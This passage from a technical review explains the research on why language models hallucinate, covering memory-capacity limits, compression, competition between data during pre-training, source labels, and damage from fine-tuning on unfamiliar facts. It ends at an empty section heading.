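A simple scheme shows where the formula comes from. It uses a long numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts one statement in 1,024. A rule accepts any one fact with probability $2^{-10}$, and all $n$ facts with probability $2^{-10n}$. Finding a rule that accepts them all takes a search through about $2^{10n}$ rules, and storing that rule's number takes $10n$ bits, or 10 per fact. The rule accepts every fact, but it also accepts one falsehood in 1,024, because the search tested rules only on facts. Guo and Li proved that a version of this scheme, built from random linear equations, reaches the minimum, though it is too slow for practical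 use.

### Why forgetting costs more

A language model's confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so in principle it could express doubt. Guo and Li scored confidence with log-loss, the kind of penalty used in pre-training. If the model gives a statement a confidence of $\hat{x}$, the penalty is $-\ln \hat{x}$ when the statement is a fact and $-\ln(1-\hat{x})$ when it is not. Let $\varepsilon_K$ be the average penalty on facts. For a given amount of memory, they proved that only one arrangement of scores is optimal:

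$$\text{every fact gets } x^*=e^{-\varepsilon_K};\qquad \text{non-facts get } \begin{cases} x^* & \text{with probability } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The divergence between these two distributions is $\log_2(1/q)$. With $b$ bits of memory per fact, therefore,

$$q=2^{-b}$$

With 10 bits per fact, $q$ is $1/1{,}024$. Out of a billion plausible falsehoods, the model accepts about a million, exactly as confidently as it accepts the facts. Each additional bit halves that number, which falls to about one at 30 bits per fact. The share $q$ depends only on the memory per fact, so changing the relative importance of the two kinds of error alters $x^*$ but not $q$.

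A comparison of two models, each with an average of 10 bits per fact, shows why forgetting facts is penalized more than being confident in a few non-facts. The first model gives a confidence of 0.99 to every fact and to one non-fact in 1,024. Its average penalty is about 0.01 on facts and 0.0045 on non-facts. The second uses 20 bits on each of half the facts and stores nothing about the rest. Nothing in its storage distinguishes a forgotten fact from a non-fact, so both get the same low score. That score can't be zero, because the penalty for giving a fact zero confidence is infinite. It has to be about 0.0045 to match the first model's penalty on non-facts. The penalty on each forgotten fact is then 5.4, and the average over all facts is 2.7, about 270 times that of the first model.

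Accepting a falsehood at 0.99 also adds a large penalty, about 4.6, but the first model does this for only one non-fact in 1,000. Log-loss therefore favours a model that recognises everything it learned and is badly wrong about a small share of everything else. When the number of plausible falsehoods is enormous, such a model still accepts a great many of them.

### Why no threshold removes the errors

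In the optimal arrangement, letting a model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold cannot filter out the falsehoods it accepts, because they have the same confidence score as the facts. A threshold below 0.99 lets through all the facts and the million falsehoods, while one above 0.99 rejects them all.

Guo and Li also proved a limit for any yes-or-no decision, however the model reaches it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of facts it rejects and $\beta$ the share of falsehoods it accepts. The memory needed per fact is then at least

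$$(1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}+\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

With 10 bits per fact, a model that accepts every fact ($\alpha = 0$) can get $\beta$ no lower than $1/1{,}024$, so at best it accepts about a million of the billion falsehoods. With the same memory, a model that rejected half the facts could lower $\beta$ to $2^{-22}$ and accept only about 240. Adding a threshold to the model described above would not achieve this, because that model's scores no longer contain the information needed. The model would have to be trained for this trade-off from the start.

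Reducing $\beta$ to zero would take unlimited memory as the set of candidates grows, unless the model also rejected every fact. The same limit applies to a chain of checks that ends in a single score, if the checks use no memory beyond the weights. Looking facts up in a document avoids the limit by adding memory from outside the model.

### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li first tested the prediction on small two-layer transformers. They chose 15,145 random 15-letter strings to serve as facts. They trained models with 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 weights to distinguish these facts from other strings, using a new random sample of the other strings at every training step. A perfect list of the facts would take about 58 bits per string, far more than any of these models could hold.

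The scores had roughly the predicted shape. In the model with one weight per fact, the facts clustered at high confidence, and a visible tail of non-facts scored in the same range. The divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made, so the models used their memory nearly as efficiently as possible. The scores fit the prediction less closely when the training penalty put little emphasis on facts, because both sets then spread out. With more emphasis on facts, the models recognised them more confidently but accepted many more non-facts and stored less information per fact. Guo and Li therefore recommend putting more emphasis on rejecting falsehoods during training.

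The prediction is less exact when facts are common among the candidates. When facts made up 3% of candidates, the excess over the minimum was 12% to 17%. When they made up 30%, it was 40% to 45%.

The second test used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion weights, which Guo and Li fine-tuned with LoRA to recognise 10,000 facts. The facts were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and the ISBNs of real books in others. To make the false ISBNs plausible, the researchers kept a real four-digit prefix, randomised the next eight digits and calculated a valid check digit. Across 12 runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Runs with real ISBNs were no more efficient than those with random numbers. Pretraining sped up learning but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off.

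The fine-tuned models stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained weight, compared with about 2 for the transformers trained from scratch. Counting weights can therefore greatly overstate the memory available for a particular set of facts.

These experiments support the predicted shape of the errors, but only when storage is severely short. In one of the ISBN runs, the model stored about 3.4 bits per fact, at which $q$ is 9%. No run came close to 10 bits per fact, so the figure of a million accepted falsehoods in a billion comes from the theorem alone.

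### From recognition to answers

A model asked for a birthday chooses among dates rather than scoring a billion statements. Suppose a model with 10 bits per fact could check each date against its memory and answer only if it accepted one. For a person whose birthday it never learned, each of the 366 possible dates would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being accepted, so the chance of accepting at least one would be about 30%. In the other 70% of cases, the model could correctly say that it doesn't know. A tiny error rate per statement can therefore become a substantial one per question. This calculation assumes that the model can use everything in its memory when it writes an answer, which real models may not be able to do.

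The theorem also assumes that every statement outside the model's stored set is false. Real models have a harder task because they are also asked about true facts that their training text never contained. Kalai and colleagues derive their minimum error rate from facts that appear rarely or never in the training text. Guo and Li exclude such facts and still find hallucination, so theirs is a separate explanation.

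The theorem doesn't cover facts that follow a pattern. A model that has learned how boiling points rise along a series of similar compounds can estimate a compound's boiling point without storing it separately. The theorem applies much better to birthdays, case citations and book numbers than to the general principles of chemistry or law.

It is less clear how little memory a large model has for such facts. Guo and Li give two reasons to expect a small budget. Training methods tend to discourage pure memorisation, and general features of language compete with isolated facts for the same capacity. If $W$ stands for the weights, $\Theta$ for the general structure and $\mathcal{K}$ for the random facts, the information that the weights hold about the facts obeys

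$$I(W;\mathcal{K})\le I(W;\Theta,\mathcal{K})-I(W;\Theta)$$

If a model's total capacity is fixed, every bit used for general structure leaves less room for facts. That structure helps predict nearly every sentence, so models tend to store it first during training. This argument comes from theory and small experiments, which don't provide a figure in bits per fact for a current commercial model.

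Guo and Li also cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and others with 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million weights, was correct about 40% of the time on people who appeared only four times in training. A model with 7.2 million weights got almost all of them wrong and wrote grammatical profiles with false details. The theorem predicts this kind of error. But training only on complete profiles does little to teach a model to leave blanks, so it would probably fill in false details whether or not limited storage was the reason it lacked the facts.

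The proof treats all statements as interchangeable, so it makes no difference which field a statement comes from. If a developer gave chemistry and law separate memories, each with 10 bits per fact, each memory would still accept one falsehood in 1,024 from its own field. Under the theorem, hallucination therefore occurs even when the model doesn't mix up fields, and separating them would reduce it only if that also gave each fact more memory.

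In the scheme with the numbered rules, the facts do share one memory. Replacing one fact would probably lead the search to a different rule and so change which falsehoods are accepted. This interdependence differs from the interference in Li's account because no fact displaces another, and an accepted falsehood about law need not contain anything from chemistry.

### Squeezing a finished model

Quantization and pruning reduce a model's storage after training, so they offer a rough test of how much its knowledge depends on that storage. Allen-Zhu and Li used GPTQ, a standard quantization method, on models that had stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did no measurable damage. An 8-bit weight can hold at most 8 bits, so these models were using about a quarter of the physical limit for factual knowledge alone. Rounding to 4 bits reduced their capacity to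 0.7 bits per weight, a loss of nearly two-thirds.

Ordinary models seem to cope with 4-bit weights much better. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with the originals on multiple-choice questions about academic knowledge and common sense. It also calculated a truthfulness score from tests of misinformation, hallucination and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user). The table gives each compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's.

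| Compression | Llama, knowledge | Llama, truthfulness | Qwen, knowledge | Qwen, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | 99.9 | 93.0 | 99.1 | 94.4 |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 99.8 | 90.9 | 99.0 | 92.8 |
| Half of all weights removed (SparseGPT) | 85.5 | 92.1 | 93.4 | 96.6 |
| Half of all weights removed (Wanda) | 83.7 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| Two of every four weights removed (SparseGPT) | 67.7 | 84.4 | 85.2 | 90.8 |
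| Two of every four weights removed (Wanda) | 61.1 | 55.7 | 82.8 | 87.2 |

The difference from Allen-Zhu and Li's result probably has at least two causes. They had filled their models with random facts, which left little spare capacity, and they measured what the models could reproduce. On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to pick the right answer from the options given. That takes much less information than recalling an exact date, so a score of 99% does not mean that the model has kept 99% of its facts.

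The averages for pruned models look better than the underlying results. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, the set of exam questions, fell from 61.4% to 40.6% when Wanda removed half its weights. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so Llama lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Its average stayed at 83.7% partly because it did better on the other tests, several of which concern everyday situations. Qwen lost much less on MMLU, falling from 71.8% to 67.0%.

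Quantization lowered the truthfulness scores by 6% to 9% while leaving the knowledge scores almost unchanged. We might expect this if compression made models more likely to accept falsehoods before it made them forget facts. But the truthfulness score also includes sycophancy and errors about supplied documents, so the drop doesn't establish that explanation. Guo and Li's theorem doesn't predict the size of the drop, because it concerns the best possible use of a given amount of memory, and compressing a trained model may waste some of the memory that remains.

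Pruning can even reduce hallucination when the model has a document to work from. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, tested five models on five collections of texts, including news articles, legal terms and medical abstracts. Following other work on summarisation, they counted a statement as a hallucination if the source did not support it, even if it was true. The pruned models hallucinated less than the originals, and the risk fell further as the researchers removed more weights. The pruned models' summaries also shared more wording with the source, which the researchers suggest is because these models relied more on the document. If so, a model with a weaker memory had less to add from its weights, though some of what the original models added may have been true.

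## How do fields compete during pre-training?

Because fields share weights, training a model on a chemistry textbook can harm its knowledge of law in two ways. The first is crowding out, where chemistry takes up storage that legal facts would otherwise have used, so the model never learns them. The second is corruption, where chemistry alters a legal fact the model has learned or takes its place in an answer. Li's account depends on corruption, because crowding out also leads to wrong answers about law, but those answers need not contain any chemistry.

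### One step, two facts

For each text, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how fast the penalty would rise if that weight increased. It then moves all the weights a small step the opposite way. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the penalties on two texts and $\eta$ is the size of the step, a step on text A changes the penalty on text B by about

$$\Delta L_B\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla L_B$$

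When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on A also improves B. When they point in opposing directions, training on A makes B worse. When they are perpendicular, training on A leaves B almost unchanged.

Suppose a model has only two weights, both starting at zero. A cue is a pair of numbers, and the model's answer is the first weight times the first number plus the second weight times the second. A legal fact has the cue (0.6, 0.8) and the right answer +1. A chemical fact has the cue (1, 0) and the right answer −1. The penalty is half the squared error, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5.

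A step on the legal fact moves the weights to (0.3, 0.4), which raises the legal answer from 0 to 0.5. It also moves the chemical answer to 0.3, further from its target of −1. A step on the chemical fact then lowers the first weight to −0.35, which reduces the legal answer to 0.11 and erases nearly four-fifths of its gain. If the correct chemical answer had been +1, the chemical step would have raised the legal answer from 0.5 to 0.71.

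The conflict in this example is temporary, because the weights (−1, 2) give both right answers. After 20 rounds of alternating steps, both answers are within 1% of their targets. But two weights can't generally fit three unrelated facts, so a third fact would probably leave lasting errors. Opposing gradients therefore slow learning when a model has spare capacity and cause lasting errors when it has none. Errors also last when two texts give different answers to exactly the same cue, because no weights can fit both.

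### How web text crowds out facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured crowding out under controlled conditions in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, with invented biographies much like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights on the mixtures, then prompted the models with openings such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". An answer counted as correct only if it matched the biography exactly.

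With 320,000 people and 32 billion tokens of training text, the smallest models learned almost none of the facts. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. That threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the text. A similar jump appeared when the researchers kept the model at 70 million weights and varied the mixture:

| Biographies as a share of the training text | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
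|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled correctly | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Guessing would score 0.44%, so at shares of 20% or less the model had learned nothing about individuals. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and accuracy stayed near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per weight after 1,000 presentations. At that rate, 70 million weights could hold 140 million bits, and these biographies contain about 15 million, so the model had enough storage for the facts but used it for something else.

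Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of packing a knapsack. They treat a well-trained model as one that has spent its storage wherever it lowers the average penalty most. On web text, the reducible part of the penalty shrinks as $A\,M^{-\alpha}$ when the model spends $M$ bits on it, so each extra bit is worth less than the last. On unrelated facts that are all equally common, every bit is worth the same, in proportion to the frequency $p$ of each fact within the biographies. If biographies make up a share $r$ of the text, storing them pays only when

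$$r\,p>(1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A model below this threshold uses all its capacity for web text. Above it, the model should use each additional bit of capacity for biographies until it has stored them all, which is why accuracy jumps instead of climbing steadily. The formula also implies that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls in proportion to $1/M^{\alpha+1}$.

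To test this, the researchers trained models on web text mixed with 10,000 biographies that appeared at widely varying frequencies. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 and measured 1.152, which means that a model twice the size can learn facts about 2.2 times rarer. They found a similar relation in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training text, though the slope differed between families.

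Below the threshold, a model with 410 million weights that had trained on a mixture with 20% biographies scored 0.42%, close to random guessing. A model of the same size that had never seen a biography scored zero. The first model had evidently learned what a birth city or an employer looks like in these texts, but not which one belonged to whom. Such a model makes plausible false statements because other text crowded out the facts about each person, but the statements need not contain anything from that other text.

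The theory also suggests discarding some facts so that the rest can appear more frequently. Gu and colleagues started with 1.28 million biographies at a 20% share, then discarded half and repeated the rest more often. Accuracy rose from 0.42% to 37.5%. It was 39.8% when they kept 56% of the biographies, but only 1.2% when they kept 62.5%. Raising the share to 30% without discarding any biographies left accuracy at 0.45%, and the average score on five general tests fell by about two points.

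They also rewrote real Wikipedia biographies as short strings of only a name, a birth date and an occupation, and added these to the original texts. With biographies at 10% of the mixture, a model with 410 million weights learned about four times as many facts when the short versions amounted to a tenth of the original biographical text, and 20 times as many when they amounted to three-tenths.

These mixtures are much richer in facts than ordinary training data. Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the tokens in the data for OLMo 2, an open model family, according to Gu and colleagues. Their theory also covers only crowding out, because it assumes that the two bodies of text share no information. It doesn't depend on subject matter, so a rare legal fact competes with common legal facts just as it does with chemistry facts, and discarding half of a field's facts can let the model learn the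 other half.

### When confident errors begin

A model that knows nothing about a person could spread its probability over all the cities it has seen, or it could confidently name one. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) again used invented biographies to track when each happens, in a transformer with 44 million weights (not counting the vectors for its vocabulary).

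The model first quickly learned how common each city, employer and so on was in the whole population. Its performance then plateaued for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, it began to learn facts about individuals. During the plateau, it was forming the attention patterns that bring a name to the point where the model has to supply an answer. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

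The paper uses "hallucination" narrowly, for overconfident predictions about people the model has never seen. The model began making these predictions when it began learning facts about individuals. Until then, its predictions for a stranger matched how often each answer occurred overall, which was the best it could do. Once it could connect known names to particular answers, it did the same for unknown names, though with less confidence than for people in its training data. This fits the associative memories described earlier, in which an unfamiliar cue overlaps with stored ones and still returns an answer. The error comes from learning to give particular answers, not from crowding out or corruption, because the model had no fact about the stranger to lose.

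Frequent facts also helped the model learn rarer ones. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, provided the imbalance was moderate. Training on a small group of people first and then on everyone increased how much the model knew at the end, because the attention patterns it learned from the small group also worked for the others. Common facts can therefore help the model learn rarer ones as well as crowd them out, and the balance depends on how much the model can reuse of what it learns from the common facts.

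### Text that is not worth learning

Allen-Zhu and Li tested a harsher mixture, in which seven-eighths of the text was junk biographies and the rest was useful ones. The junk was drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared in training. When models saw each useful fact 100 times, they stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than models that saw those facts equally often without junk. The difference fell to threefold with 300 exposures and 1.3-fold with 1,000. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people in many variations did not reduce the useful knowledge stored.

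This differs from what Gu and colleagues observed. The random junk can't have filled the models' storage, because the models learned almost nothing from it and extra repetition recovered most of the loss. Opposing gradients are a more likely cause. Each junk biography pushes the weights toward an arbitrary answer for a name that looks like any other, which sometimes undoes what the model had learned about useful names. But both kinds of text were biographies, so the interference occurred within one kind of knowledge.

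Allen-Zhu and Li removed most of the damage by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography. This reduced the loss after 100 presentations from 20-fold to twofold and eliminated it after 300. The token becomes part of the cue, so the model can learn the useful biographies while treating the rest as noise. They predict that putting the source's name, such as wikipedia.org, on every training document would have a similar effect, because the model would work out on its own which sources are useful. Their main test was easier because a single token marked all the useful biographies.

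### Source labels in larger models

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried this with real web text and models of 600 million to 8 billion weights. They put the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% across ten tests, compared with 55.7% for one trained without labels, and matched an unlabelled model trained on 50% more text.

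Scores rose from 36.1% to 36.3% on the MMLU exam questions and from 35.2% to 38.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each figure comes from one training run and at most 1,000 questions, so a difference of a few points on a single test could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues concluded from experiments with scrambled addresses that the label's main role is to group documents from the same source.

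Naming each text's topic and format did not raise average scores in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), though it should have if the labels work by separating fields. The paper compared labels for 24 topics and 24 formats with full web addresses and with quality scores, using a model of 1.5 billion weights. With five worked examples in each prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, while the unlabelled model and the one trained with topic and format labels both averaged 46.7%. Without worked examples, even the addresses gained only 0.2 points. Fan and colleagues also could not reproduce the improvement from Gao and colleagues' recipe, which has an unlabelled final stage, perhaps because the new study used different data and tests.

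A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that detailed labels helped. Another language model described the topic and format of each document without a fixed list of categories. These labels raised the average to 47.3%, and the model trained with them overtook the unlabelled one after 80 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Broad topic labels again gave no improvement.

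This is weak evidence against the idea that confusion between fields harms a model much, because a label such as "law" or "chemistry" ought to reduce such confusion. Another possible explanation is that a document's broad field is usually clear within a sentence or two, so the label may add nothing that attention could not already extract. None of these tests counted errors that crossed from one field to another.

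Labels can also make a model worse at handling short prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial texts with known hidden categories. Models trained with labels were less accurate at inferring the category from a short prompt than models trained without them, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. This is a drawback because many factual questions are short.

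### What a model learns from sources that disagree

Texts can also conflict because they say different things, as quantum physics and Dalton's chemistry do about the atom. Suppose that 70% of the texts continue a given passage with one answer and 30% with another. If the model gives the first answer a probability $p$, its average penalty is

$$-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The minimum is at $p=0.7$, so pre-training rewards a model for storing both answers in proportion to their frequency. Greedy decoding would always give the more common answer, while sampling at a temperature of 1 would give the less common one 30% of the time.

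True answers might still have an advantage if errors are harder to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In the other, every problem of a given type contained an error from the same false rule. He then measured the correct solution's share of the probability given to all the solutions that the generator could have produced:

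$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Summing the probabilities of all the wrong answers matters because the usual test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, can mislead. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong answers 5%, the correct answer wins every comparison, even though the model is as likely to give a wrong answer as the correct one.

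With random errors, the correct share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights. The smaller models showed no preference for truth, partly because they gave some probability to solutions that never appeared in training. With the consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and close to 50% once Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Models of up to 3 billion weights showed the same contrast. In these experiments the models weakly disfavoured scattered errors but not a consistent false system. (One other false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, did lose some probability to the correct solution.)

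When the false rule was more common than the truth, the model preferred it. It favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when they made up 80%. Real text gave a similar result when the true and false versions were equally common. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan", and the models did not favour the original paragraphs.

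The paper's first version made a stronger claim, that models prefer whichever account has the shorter description. Krestnikov withdrew it because the effect disappeared when he counted every possible wrong answer. He also withdrew the claims that models of every size prefer the truth and that models favour consistent errors over the truth.

Dalton's atom belongs to a consistent system, so these results give little reason to expect training to filter it out. But Krestnikov's models saw both solutions after the same problem, with no clue to which would come next, whereas the text around a statement about the atom usually provides one. It would be corruption if a model gave Dalton's answer in a passage plainly about quantum physics. If the prompt gives no theory, a model that describes the atom as indivisible has reproduced one of its sources, which is neither crowding out nor corruption.

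Models can partly separate what they learn from conflicting sources when the context indicates the source. Gao and colleagues trained a model with source names, then put different web addresses before commonsense questions. The model answered 60.9% correctly after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. The weights were identical in both cases, so the difference came from the address.

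Without such a cue, a model may recall only one side of a disagreement. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) examined little-known questions to which sources give two different answers. For people, organisations and events, models recalled both answers 38.7% of the time on average. For government and civic affairs, they recalled both 12.0% of the time and only one 55.6% of the time. For consumer products, the figures were 6.2% and 62.1%. The study suggests that uneven exposure may explain part of this gap, because developers often repeat Wikipedia in training data, while vote counts and product prices may appear less often. That part of the gap would come from models storing less about some fields, not from one field corrupting another.

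## Why does fine-tuning on new facts damage old ones?

Pre-training mixes text from every field, so researchers can seldom tell which facts interfered with which others. Fine-tuning makes this easier to test because they can check what a model knows, teach it a chosen set of new facts, and then ask the old questions again. After such training, models often get questions wrong that they used to answer correctly.

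### Unfamiliar facts in the training set

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran this test on Google's PaLM 2-S with short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, and as highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten sets. The unknown facts made up 36% of the questions.

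They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. When the researchers stopped training at peak performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the set, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all. A model trained only on unknown facts then answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% at the earlier stopping point. A model trained for as long on highly known facts scored 98.4%.

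Test accuracy, in per cent, followed a simple formula:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, as fractions of the whole set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell by 4.2 points after its peak, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

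Gekhman and colleagues suspected that a model rewarded for answers its own knowledge doesn't support may learn to give such answers elsewhere. But the same figures could arise if the new facts pushed old ones out of a full memory, or if they disturbed old facts stored in a similar way.

### Habit, capacity or overlap

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning, which excludes facts it never knew.

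They first repeated the earlier experiment with Qwen 2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts about places and creative works. Accuracy on known facts kept out of training peaked at 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained the model without the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%. In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, learning the unknown facts lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points. The small model's accuracy dropped more on facts it had recalled with only some of the prompts, from about 64% to 43%.

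In the deciding experiment, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries up to a million invented places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and training procedure were the same for both. If fine-tuning teaches the model a general habit of answering, both kinds of name should do similar damage to old facts. If the model runs out of capacity, the damage should depend on the number of new facts. If similar representations interfere with each other, the realistic names should do more damage.

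The model learned all the new facts whether the places had realistic names or random identifiers. With realistic names, the damage to old facts grew with the number of new facts and reached 39 points at a million. With random identifiers, it stayed between 0 and 4 points however many facts were added. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented names or random labels made little difference, so the damage depended on the places' names.

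Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's vectors for each kind of name were to its vectors for real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 facts using each kind of name.

| Name of the invented place | Average similarity to real cities | Loss on old facts |
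|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model's vectors for old facts also moved more when the new names were realistic. While the model learned the question format, its vectors for known places in a middle layer shifted by about 5% (measured as one minus cosine similarity), whether the new names were realistic or random identifiers. The shift stayed there with random identifiers but grew to about 11% with realistic names.

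A shortage of storage does not explain these results well. Storing a million choices among about 200 countries takes 7.6 million bits. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, this model could hold about 3 billion bits. Even if it was already full, the new facts should have displaced only about 0.25% of its knowledge, far too little to explain a loss of 39 points. By the same arithmetic, the random identifiers did not come close to filling the model, so their harmlessness is little evidence of what happens when storage runs out.

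The habit explanation is harder to dismiss, because the results rule out only a habit that applies to every question, and the model could have learned a narrower one. After training on thousands of place-like names with arbitrary countries, it might rely less on facts it learned earlier when a question contains a place-like name. Training on strings that begin with "Loc_" would produce that habit only for such strings. One test would be to check whether a wrong answer about Milan tends to match the countries of the invented names most similar to "Milan", as interference between individual facts would predict.

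### Why overlap should matter

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear associative memory, in which fine-tuning adds new cue-answer pairs to the matrix that holds the old ones. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the overlap between the cues for Bergadena and Milan. The risk to an old fact should grow with the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared overlap between their cues and its own. The risk should be smaller for facts that the model recalls with a wide margin, which fits the heavier losses among facts it had recalled unreliably.

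The theory ranks the four kinds of name correctly, but it doesn't fit the measured similarities when the number of facts varies. For a million random identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45, the squared cosines add up to at least 200,000. For ten thousand realistic names, they can't add up to more than 10,000, because no squared cosine exceeds one, yet the realistic names did more damage. Perhaps a language model's vectors share a large common part that raises every cosine without making two subjects easier to confuse, or perhaps the overlap that matters is in another layer. The theory's proof also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, whereas the experiment reused the same countries.

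Every fact in this experiment links a location to its country. Bergadena and Milan are both places, and both questions ask for a country, so the experiment shows interference between very similar items. It doesn't test whether learning geography harms knowledge of chemistry. The random identifiers did no harm, which if anything suggests that facts with distant cues rarely disturb each other.

### Shared wording

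New facts can resemble old ones in the question they answer as well as in the name they involve. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of these people through further pre-training and reserved half of that group for testing. The remaining 1,000 people supplied unknown facts for fine-tuning.

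In the basic experiment, fine-tuning covered all four attributes, and the researchers replaced the known people with unknown ones for one attribute at a time. Accuracy on that attribute for the test people fell by an average of 29 points. For birth years, it fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. The other three attributes lost only 1.5 points on average, probably because their training examples still came from known people. A small number of unknown examples did severe damage when they were the only examples of an attribute, but far less when there were also known examples.

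Dang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether a person's birth year is an odd number, and tested it on reworded versions. One version used almost the same words but asked whether the year was even. Another kept the meaning but changed the wording, asking whether the year of birth could "be classified under the category of odd values". The table gives averages over 12 such questions. Shared wording is the proportion of tokens in the test question that also appear in the trained question.

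| Test question compared with the trained one | Shared wording | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9% |

Changing the words reduced the damage much more than changing the meaning. However, all the versions ask about the same attribute of a person, so they differ in meaning only narrowly, such as odd versus even birth years, and not by field. The result still suggests how damage could cross between fields, because a question about a chemist and one about a judge may use nearly the same words.

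The damage coincided with a shift in attention. After learning unknown facts, the model attended less to the person's name when it began its answer, and so relied more on the rest of the question. When Dang and colleagues added a training penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their earlier values, the model lost much less accuracy on the attribute with unknown facts. The shift resembles the early stage of training that Nichani and colleagues analysed, in which a model answers from the relation alone. It also gives the habit explanation a possible mechanism, since a model could carry reduced attention to names from one question to another. Interference between similar cues and the shift in attention may both contribute to the damage.

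### Damage to unrelated questions

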